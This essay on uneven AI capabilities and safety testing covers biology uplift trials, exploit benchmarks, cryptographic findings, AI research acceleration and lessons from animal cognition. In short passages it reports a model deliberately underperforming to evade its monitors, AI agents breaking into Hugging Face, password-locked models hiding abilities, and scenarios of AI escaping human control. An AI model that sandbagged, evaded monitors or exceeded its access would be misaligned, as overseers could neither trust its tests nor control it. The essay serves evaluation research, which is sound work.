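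This is a good reply, because a varied battery requires a much weaker assumption than a single proxy does. The tester has to assume only that a capable model will pass at least one of several tests, rather than one particular test. A tester who gave Model G all four yeast tasks would see it plan the project, and so would not clear it.

The benefit disappears if the company averages the results, because D and G have the same average. The company could keep the benefit by clearing only models that fail every task, but then it couldn't clear even Model C, the weakest of the five, because C can answer textbook questions. The company could ignore those questions as too easy to matter, but that is a judgment about the order of the tasks, so the battery reduces the need for the ordering assumption without removing it.

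The benefit also depends on capable models failing the tests for different reasons. Suppose a capable model has a 10% chance of failing each of three proxy tests. If the failures are independent, it fails all three only 0.1% of the time. But if 5% of capable models fail all three for a shared reason, such as a format they handle badly, and any other failures are independent, the chance is just over 5%, about fifty times as high. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it. Deliberate underperformance would also be a shared reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform deliberately without its monitors noticing, in experiments that pushed it to evade them.

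Experts can find out why a model failed, which automated tests can't do. If the model made a trivial slip, they can correct it and see how far the model gets. They can also try another route. But their sense of what is easy and hard comes mostly from working with people, and skilled consultants were poor judges of which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong. Experts may also never see the model that most needs their attention, because deep dives are optional under OpenAI's rules and seem least necessary when a model fails the automated tests.

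AI research capability can be assessed almost entirely without proxies. Google notes that outsiders are unlikely to try harder than Google itself to speed up AI research with its models, so it can look at how much the models have sped up its own work. It can't do the same for weapons because it isn't trying to build any.

Real progress is hard to interpret, though. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace this year without AI tools, but the tools doubled it back to normal. Despite their effect, progress has not accelerated by Anthropic's current wording, so this part of the threshold isn't met. Such evidence also arrives late, because a company has to use a model for some time before it can see the effect.

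A company can also rely less on the model being incapable. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but lists as a limitation that these abilities may be stronger than the company believes. It also argues that the models are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they were. If the ordering assumption were wrong for one of these models, Anthropic would lose only part of its argument.

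## How strengths and weaknesses combine into danger

Companies set thresholds one domain at a time, and a test usually examines one skill. But a harmful project often takes several skills, and the model doesn't have to supply all of them. The danger of an uneven model therefore depends on whether causing the harm requires every skill or just one, and on who can supply the skills the model lacks.

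### Every skill or any one of them

Suppose a project has three steps and fails unless all three succeed. An uneven model has a 95%, 90% and 10% chance of succeeding at the respective steps, while an even model has a 65% chance at each, so both average 65%. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the project is the product of the three chances, which is 8.6% for the uneven model and 27% for the even one.

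Now suppose a person takes over the third step and succeeds 80% of the time. The uneven model and the person complete 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68%, of their attempts. The even model and the person complete 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.80, or 34%, so the ranking reverses.

| | Uneven model | Even model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completes all three steps alone | 8.6% | 27% |
| Completes all three with a person doing the third | 68% | 34% |
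| Completes at least one step alone | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The person's help makes the uneven model eight times as likely to finish, but the even model only 1.2 times as likely. The person only has to get the third step right more than about 32% of the time to raise the uneven model's chance of finishing above 27%, which is the even model's chance without help.

The last row covers harms that need only one of several skills, so weakness in one skill doesn't prevent the harm if another is strong enough. For a given average chance of success, an even profile gives the best chance of succeeding at everything and the worst chance of succeeding at one or more things. This is because the product of several numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, which applies to the chances of failure as well as the chances of success.

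A tester may not know which skills are needed to cause a particular harm. If the third step turned out to be unnecessary, the uneven model would succeed about 86% of the time and the even one 42%. A tester who had cleared the uneven model because of its weak third step would have underestimated its chance of success by a factor of ten. Testers can also overestimate the danger, because a model with several alarming strengths might lack an essential skill that nobody thought to test.

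Repeated attempts can also partly make up for a weakness. If the uneven model gets ten independent tries at the third step, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Its chance of finishing the project rises to 56%, compared with 42% for an even model with the same ten tries at that step. So a weakness gives less protection when failures are easy to notice and do little to set the project back.

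### Specialists and generalists

Morris and colleagues make two seemingly conflicting claims about the safety of uneven systems. They argue that a model with superhuman skill in a narrow field may lack the common sense to use it safely, which they call the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. They also argue that a very uneven model may be too specialized to carry out a plan across several fields without human help, which would make it less likely than a more even model to escape human control.

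Both claims can be true of the same model. Escaping control would presumably take many skills, so one weak skill would hinder it, as it does when the uneven model works alone. An accident doesn't require a completed plan, so it may take only one strong skill used in the wrong place, even if the model is bad at everything else.

The specialist claim is reasonable, but it is about models acting by themselves. Morris and colleagues expect that a model that needs help will get more human oversight, which doesn't follow if the person helping wants to do harm. The uneven model may then be more dangerous than one with more even abilities, so the same weakness could reduce the risk of losing control while doing little to prevent misuse.

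The help may also come from another AI model. Suppose a second uneven model has success chances of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95 at the same three steps. Each model finishes the project 8.6% of the time alone. If the better model does each step, they finish it 81% of the time. A developer that tested them separately could conclude that both were below the danger threshold.

The Golem claim is harder to assess, because poor judgement can look the same as bad aims. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could be an example of either. If they didn't understand the consequences, a model whose weakest abilities were stronger might have behaved better. But if they understood and went ahead anyway, better planning could have made them more dangerous.

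Morris and colleagues also argue that catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill, so improvement in an AI system's weakest skills is a warning sign. Biology, computer security and AI research are useful tests of this argument because each requires a different combination of skills, and people would have to supply different skills that the AI lacks.

### Biology

In biology, knowing why an experiment failed and being able to carry it out are separate skills. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test measures the first with questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

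That is a large spike, but it didn't extend to every similar test. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology lab work. Another test had 108 open-ended questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures, and every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models on both.

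The most direct evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 and describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

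Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the team tracked.

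This is roughly what one would expect when an uneven assistant helps with a project in which every step has to work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on the DNA assembly task. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as everyone else's. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to show than to describe.

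Even a real improvement at one step might not have shown up in the final count. The success rate for growing cells was 1.24 times as high with AI as without it. If that improvement had carried through to the whole project and nothing else had changed, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%. That is roughly one extra person out of 77, which a trial of this size could not detect.

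The trial is therefore much better evidence against a huge effect than against a modest one. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the interval includes effects large enough to be worrying.

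AI helped far more with work on a screen. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices.

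In the same study, models working alone often beat novices using models, so working together can add mistakes as well as fill gaps. The three-step calculation assumes that a team gives each step to whoever is better at it, but a novice may not know when to trust the model. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

Smaller studies mostly show the same divide between writing and doing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of human uplift since 2023. A laboratory study by Anthropic with eight people found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to establish it. Anthropic's planning trials found larger effects, of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's 2024 trial, with 50 experts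 and 50 students, is an exception. Like the planning trials, it involved no laboratory work, but it found mild uplift at most. It used GPT-4, so the difference may be because the later models were better.

Novices may be the wrong people to study. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help to experts matters more and comes sooner. An example with a few hypothetical people shows where this is right. The first two steps of their project require knowledge, and the third requires laboratory skill. Each person works with the uneven model, and whichever of the two is better at a step does it.

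| Person | Chances at the three steps | Finishes alone | Finishes with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| Trained technician | 0.30, 0.30, 0.80 | 7.2% | 68% |
| Top specialist | 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 | 65% | 68% |

The novice's chances rise by the largest factor, but the technician's rise by far the most in absolute terms, by 61 percentage points. The specialist gains almost nothing because the specialist already has the model's strengths. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, similarly suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial couldn't test this properly because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

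That gap matters for the thresholds. OpenAI's High level concerns novices, so the trial tests it fairly directly. Anthropic's level for known kinds of weapons covers people with a basic technical background, some of whom would be more like the technician.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Experts and professional forecasters misjudged the task even at the time, expecting 12% of people to finish without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that such people would expect a human-caused outbreak to become about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a larger, fivefold uplift. Perhaps they didn't expect a fivefold increase in likelihood because laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker would need.

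Safety frameworks were well prepared for this case. Morris and colleagues list weapons uplift among the spikes that all three companies' 2025 policies were meant to detect. Anthropic had already put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly because of its planning trials, without waiting for proof that its help with planning would carry over to a laboratory. That still seems sensible, given how little the trial can rule out.

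### Computer security

An attack on a computer system also takes a series of steps, but the model can do all of them itself because none requires physical work. It can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so it may need only a few more tries to overcome a weakness that would delay laboratory work for weeks.

This can change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old. Over a few weeks, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of such flaws, many of them critical.

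*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which breaks an attack into 16 abilities in five tiers and tests models on 41 flaws that developers have already fixed. Every language model tested could at least trigger the flaws, so a test that stopped there would have shown little difference between them. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the same software, though one did so twice using its developer's private software.

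A sudden improvement in a model's weakest step can make it much more dangerous. In the three-step example, raising the uneven model's chance of success at the third step from 0.10 to 0.80 increases its average by only about a third, from 0.65 to 0.88, but makes the model eight times as likely to finish the project. A developer that watched the average, or only the first steps, could easily miss that the model had become good at every step this kind of attack needs, even if it remained weak at other tasks.

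ExploitGym sets 898 tasks based on known flaws and gives a model two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 by using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. If attacks through other flaws also count, the totals rise to 226 and 36. Nearly a third of Mythos Preview's successes came through a flaw other than the intended one.

An attack fails if any of its steps fails, but an attacker with many flaws to choose from needs only one attack to work. Opus 4.6's 15 successes are 1.7% of the tasks. If a target had 50 independent flaws and a model had a 1.7% chance of exploiting each, it would get in about 57% of the time. Real targets are harder, because the benchmark supplied details of each flaw and switched off some defences. Flaws in one system also aren't independent. Still, the risk to a large target may not be negligible even when a model's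 success rate on a test is very low.

Defenders can also fix the many flaws. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could repair important software, and attackers can't get in through a flaw that a developer has fixed everywhere. But defenders have to deal with every flaw, which means repairing it as well as finding it.

Mythos Preview's lead didn't last long. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

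When Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI's framework already had a threshold for this kind of skill, while Anthropic's still had none three months later. But Cheng and colleagues say the model's ability to develop attacks was one of the main reasons Anthropic limited its release, so Anthropic did act on this strength without a threshold.

### Cryptography

Breaking cryptography comes closer to needing only one skill. Cryptographers protect data with mathematical problems they believe are too hard to solve, so a model that is outstanding at mathematics might find a weakness even if it were bad at laboratory work, interpreting photographs and ordinary hacking. Mathematics is also one of current models' strongest abilities.

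In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

People were still needed, though perhaps less than in biology. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running the code, because it works in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme. The improvement against AES is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts may still have to make sure that the theorem means what its authors think it means. Relying on people to check results protects against false claims more than against misuse, since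 an attacker with a working method could try it without that check.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced more serious findings on December 5. Tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are as old as the methods themselves. They don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say they are not an immediate threat to the public.

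The two companies have told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. This is prudent, but it means outsiders can't tell how much the models did, how much the researchers added, or what further steps a real attack would take. The findings are strong evidence that a spike in mathematical ability can become a security problem, but they do little to show that the spike is enough by itself to cause harm.

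A weak cryptographic method is slow to fix because everyone who relies on it has to replace it, while a flaw in one program may need only one update. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards in several years' time and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers may take longer.

None of the three companies has a threshold specifically for breaking cryptography. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack includes inventing new kinds of attack, but the model must also carry them out, so a model that found a mathematical weakness and left people to exploit it might not meet the threshold. Google's critical level might apply if the finding added enough expected harm. Anthropic and OpenAI tested for the ability before release anyway, so they noticed it in time to warn the government. This supports broad testing, since a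 company that tested only for abilities named in its thresholds could have missed it.

### AI research

Research differs from both kinds of harm because a weak skill usually delays a project without ruining it. If a model can't choose a good experiment, a researcher can choose one, and the work continues at a human pace until the next step the model can do. The model's effect on research therefore depends on how much of the total time it saves.

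Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 for engineering and 40 for choosing and interpreting experiments. An uneven model that makes the engineering ten times faster but speeds up nothing else cuts the project to 46 days. An even model that makes all the work twice as fast cuts it to 50. If engineering took only 30 of the 100 days, the uneven model would cut the project only to 73 days, while the even one would still cut it to 50. Morris and colleagues make the same point without numbers and cite earlier research suggesting that engineering is a serious bottleneck in machine learning. If so, a model that is strong at software engineering could speed up AI research considerably even if it rarely produces good research ideas.

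People already seem to divide ordinary programming this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. The data cover users of the tool in general, so they may not describe work inside a leading laboratory.

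*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated Claude led 26% of the company's own research work in August 2026. The figure had been under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the 26% figure could be inaccurate if the models overrated their own contribution or defined "leading" loosely.

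A share of the work also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be smaller, because Claude takes some time and its work may need correction. It could also be much larger, because the estimate leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead.

METR, an outside evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Its main estimate, as summarised by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

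The restriction to well-specified tasks is important because current models do these tasks best. They could progress more slowly on vaguer work, such as deciding which results matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

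Anthropic had set a threshold for this case in advance, and one way to cross it is for overall AI progress to double in speed. METR's estimate is close to that, but for a narrower set of abilities. An uneven model could double the pace of progress on tasks with clear answers but not elsewhere, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

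The specialist argument is less reassuring here than Morris and colleagues' version might suggest. Claude still depends on people for much of Anthropic's research, but those people want the research to succeed, so they fill Claude's gaps as quickly as they can. Their involvement also gives them chances to notice problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents, alongside how much research the agents do. If the share of research that Claude leads keeps rising as it did between February and August, the company will have to provide that oversight deliberately, because fewer steps of the work will require a person.

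## Bringing out what a system can do

Estimates of what a model can do at each step of a project come from tests, which may not bring out everything it can do. Psychologists separate *competence*, the ability a subject has, from *performance*, what it shows on a particular task. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell illustrates this in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* with an old dispute about babies. Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think babies do know, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements.

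Safety testers care mostly about competence, because somebody else may later run the same model under better conditions. Animal researchers have long seen subjects fail a test and then pass a different version of it. They have also mistakenly credited animals with abilities the animals lacked.

### Animals that failed until the test changed

An animal passes the mark test if it uses a mirror to find and touch a mark on its own body that it couldn't otherwise notice. Two Asian elephants failed an early version, in which the mirror was fairly small and out of reach of their trunks. In *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (2006), Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror 244 centimetres square that they could touch and try to look behind. The team painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible one on the other, to control for the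 smell and feel of the paint. On the first day of marking, one elephant, Happy, touched her head on or near the white cross 12 times while at the mirror or soon afterwards, and never touched the side with the invisible cross.

The other two elephants didn't touch their marks, and in later rounds Happy didn't either. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that a smudge of paint means little to an animal that throws dust over itself. They may well be right, in which case the mark test is a poor one for elephants even with a good mirror. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, a 2023 review, calls the evidence very uncertain because it comes from a single elephant. But *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) still lists Asian elephants among the species that have shown signs of self-recognition.

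Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, tested elephants' awareness of their bodies without a mirror. An elephant stood on a mat and had to pick up a stick tied to the mat and pass it to a person, which it could do only after stepping off. The elephants stepped off more often than in control trials where they didn't need to. Knowing that one's body is in the way is a different ability from recognising it in a mirror, but one that elephants have more reason to care about.

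Gibbons have long, hooked fingers that help them swing from branches but make it hard to pick things up from a flat surface. In 1967 Benjamin Beck gave four gibbons strings tied to pieces of banana and raised the ends of the strings so that the gibbons could grasp them. (Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* describes a stick instead of strings.) Cunningham (2006) reports in *Cognitive Flexibility in Gibbons (Hylobatidae)* that the gibbons solved the simplest layout in under nine seconds on average. In the hardest layout, the string ran around a peg, and the gibbon had to pull the end that at first moved the food further away. All four solved it, in 94 seconds on average, though they nearly always tried the wrong end first.

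In *Gibbon strategies in a food competition task*, Sánchez-Amaro, Ball and Rossano (2021) credit the raised ends with better participation and performance than in earlier studies. But Beck's gibbons also pulled strings that had no food attached. Beck thought they found string interesting, while Cunningham points out that they may not have understood what the string was for. A gibbon that pulls any string within reach, for either reason, will pass the simplest test. In Cunningham's experiments, gibbons could rake in food when the rake was already lined up with it, but did poorly when they had to line it up themselves. So their hands seem to explain only some of the earlier failures.

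Researchers dispute whether chimpanzees know what others can see. Povinelli and Eddy (1996), in *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, let chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees chose well when the other person had turned away, but were as likely to beg from a person with a bucket over the head as from one without.

*Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000) used a competitive task instead of a begging task. A low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee entered a room from opposite sides to get two pieces of food, and in the key trials a barrier hid one piece from the high-ranking animal. The low-ranking one went for the hidden piece more often. It had a small head start, so it couldn't wait to see where its rival went. A follow-up, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare,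 Call and Tomasello, 2001), found that low-ranking chimpanzees also got more food when the rival hadn't seen where the experimenters hid it.

Their explanation is that chimpanzees nearly always compete for food that one animal can keep for itself, so a helpful human offering it makes little sense to them. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) add that almost all the negative laboratory results came from tests of cooperative communication with people, while many of the suggestive observations in the wild involved competition.

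This redesign has not convinced everyone. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments of this kind. Their low-ranking chimpanzees also ended up with more of the hidden food, but that could happen because the rival took the piece it could see and left. The result didn't replicate on the more telling measure, which piece the low-ranking animal chose first. Even the chimpanzees that tended to approach the hidden food first didn't distinguish between barriers that blocked the rival's view and barriers that didn't.

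Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, then found the skill again, but only in some layouts of the testing space, perhaps because the layout affects how intense the competition is. If they are right, a researcher who used the wrong layout or relied on the begging test would have wrongly concluded that chimpanzees lack the ability.

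### Clever Hans

The opposite error is to credit a system with an ability it doesn't have. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tell the time and recognise playing cards, tapping out the answers with a hoof. He could perform without his owner present, which seemed to rule out a trick, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. According to Mitchell, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907 through careful experiments. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for tiny changes of expression that signalled when to stop tapping, which even Pfungst couldn't suppress in his own face.

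The mistake is still easy to make. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many animal studies get published without proper controls for such cues. In one typical design, the person who sets out the choices also watches the animal choose and records the result.

Test materials can also contain cues. In a 2007 study, babies watched a wooden shape struggle up a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the babies then reached for the helper. But the shape had also bounced at the top of the hill, and a second team found in 2012 that babies preferred whichever puppet appeared in the episodes with bouncing. The original team disputed this. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

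The first elephant researchers gave the elephants too little help, while Hans's questioners unintentionally gave him too much. So a tester who improves the conditions until a subject succeeds has to make sure that the new conditions aren't supplying the answer.

### What the animal work suggests for testing AI

*Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) warns of both errors in AI research. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane and colleagues, 2025) offers five rules. Testers should design controls as if they were trying to prove themselves wrong, vary the materials, look at how a subject fails as well as how often, separate claims about behaviour from claims about its cause, and suit the test to the subject. Mitchell has a similar list of six, which adds that researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human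 traits in animals and machines.

Varying the materials can change the result even when the task stays the same. Rane and colleagues describe pigeons that had to pick the picture that matched a sample. With a set of 24 pictures, the pigeons memorised individual answers, but with sets of up to 768 they switched to a general rule. A test with few items may therefore not reveal whether a subject could learn the rule.

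Their own experiment tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on *transitive inference*, which means working out that A is bigger than C when told that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-4o got the three-item version right every time. The team then gave it seven-item chains, presented as six neighbouring pairs, and asked about every possible pair. Some chains ranked animals correctly by size, some ranked them in the wrong order, and some used random strings of characters. The team also switched between the words "bigger than" and the symbol ">", which shouldn't matter to a system that is reasoning about order.

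The last version came from animal research and used no word for "bigger". The model saw two unrelated words, chose one, and learned whether it was correct. The seven words had a hidden order, and the earlier word in each neighbouring pair was always correct. GPT-4o saw each of the six pairs ten times and usually mastered them within three to five attempts. The team then tested it on new pairs, such as the second word and the sixth. They left the first and last words out of these pairs because the first had always been right and the last always wrong, so a model could have answered correctly without inference. They repeated the procedure ten times with different pairings.

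| Version | GPT-4o's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Three items | 100% |
| Seven animals in order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in the wrong order | 78% |
| Words learned by trial and error | 40% (guessing gives 50%) |

The drop from 97% to 78% suggests that GPT-4o relied partly on facts about animals from its training. This is a mild version of the Clever Hans effect, because a tester who used only true rankings of animals would have overestimated the model's reasoning.

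Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference. The 40% result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because nothing in the last version of the test told the model that the words had an order. It may have treated the six pairs as separate facts to remember. Pigeons and monkeys also get no explanation, but they aren't usually taught through a single written conversation. The team's own rule is to suit the test to the subject, so the obvious next step would be to tell GPT-4o that there is an order and test it again. A large improvement would mean that it could make the inference but had failed to recognize that the task called for it.

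High scores can also mislead. Mitchell's group gave leading models of 2025 simple visual puzzles, written out as grids of numbers, and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the models answered correctly, they gave the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, so accuracy alone overstated their reasoning. The models did badly when the puzzles were shown as pictures, but here accuracy alone understated their reasoning, because they sometimes stated the right rule and then got something else wrong, such as the size of the grid.

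Rane and colleagues recommend Morgan's Canon, an old rule in animal research that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one could explain its behaviour. The rule is sensible for theories about minds, but less so for safety testing. If a model can break into a server, it hardly matters to the owner whether it reasoned or matched a pattern from its training data. Testers should discount a result that relied on a shortcut only if the shortcut would fail outside the test, like Hans's, which depended on the questioner knowing the answer.

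### From better prompts to expert help

Testers can bring out more of a model's ability in several ways. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to compare cheap ones on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their measure, the *compute-equivalent gain*, is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed for the same improvement. Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The models in that survey are long out of date, but it is still true that people who could never afford to train a leading model may be able to improve one.

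Changing the prompt takes the least work of any method, and a small change in format can matter a lot. Language models read text as tokens, which may split a number in an awkward place. If a model splits digits into threes from the left, 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 6789 becomes 678 and 9, so the thousands and units don't line up for addition. Splitting from the right lines them up, giving 12 and 345, and 6 and 789. Voudouris and colleagues report that splitting from the right can greatly improve arithmetic, so some of the models' apparent weakness came from the way they received the numbers.

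The form of the question can also hide an ability. Mitchell cites a 2024 study in which small language models gave higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did poorly when asked to judge the grammar. More guidance doesn't always help. In the experiment with consultants, those given GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting did worse on the brand task than those given only GPT-4.

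Tools and the software around a model have produced some of the largest recent gains. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, GPT-6 Astra gained about 36 points from software that preserved its reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained even more when it could write programs that described the rules. The tests are puzzle games, so the figures don't measure how much the same software would add in biology or hacking.

*More computation per task* lets a model reason for longer or try several answers. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of ARC-AGI puzzles with a limited budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Mitchell says the higher score cost nearly $5,000 per task. A tester with an ordinary budget would have missed the gain of about 12 points, but a government or a well-funded criminal group might be able to pay for it.

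How much extra attempts help depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct one. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. With ten independent attempts and a reliable way to check them, it succeeds 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If nobody can tell which attempt is right and the tester picks one at random, the success rate stays at 30%.

*Fine-tuning* can bring out abilities that prompts don't. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tested this by training models to hide a known ability unless the prompt contained a password. On multiple-choice questions, good prompts recovered the ability without the password. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models that hid it most robustly. An ability hidden on purpose may not behave like one that a model merely fails to use, but the experiment suggests that testing with prompts alone can miss abilities.

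OpenAI used fine-tuning in a safety decision in 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It concluded that neither reached its High capability level. This is better evidence than a low score from the released version, because an attacker could also fine-tune the model.

*Expert help* is the most expensive method and the hardest to interpret. METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) asks testers to separate spurious failures, which a little more work could fix, from failures that reflect a real limit. An expert can often tell the difference. For example, if a model states the right rule for a visual puzzle but draws a grid of the wrong size, it has probably failed for a minor reason, and the expert could supply the size and let it continue.

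But an expert who keeps correcting a model may end up doing the task for it, as the questioners did for Hans. The tester can use Pfungst's control here too, choosing a helper who doesn't know the answer and so can't give it away. The tester can also measure how well the expert does alone. If the expert succeeds 60% of the time alone and 65% with the model, the model adds little, even though their joint score is fairly high.

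Searching for the best set-up can also overestimate a model's ability by chance. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on a 100-question test, and the model's true success rate is 55% with each. Luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 9 points too high on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the success rate on another. A safety tester may not mind an overestimate in a single test, but developers who expect elicited scores to be inflated may start to discount accurate ones too.

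### Each domain has its own gap

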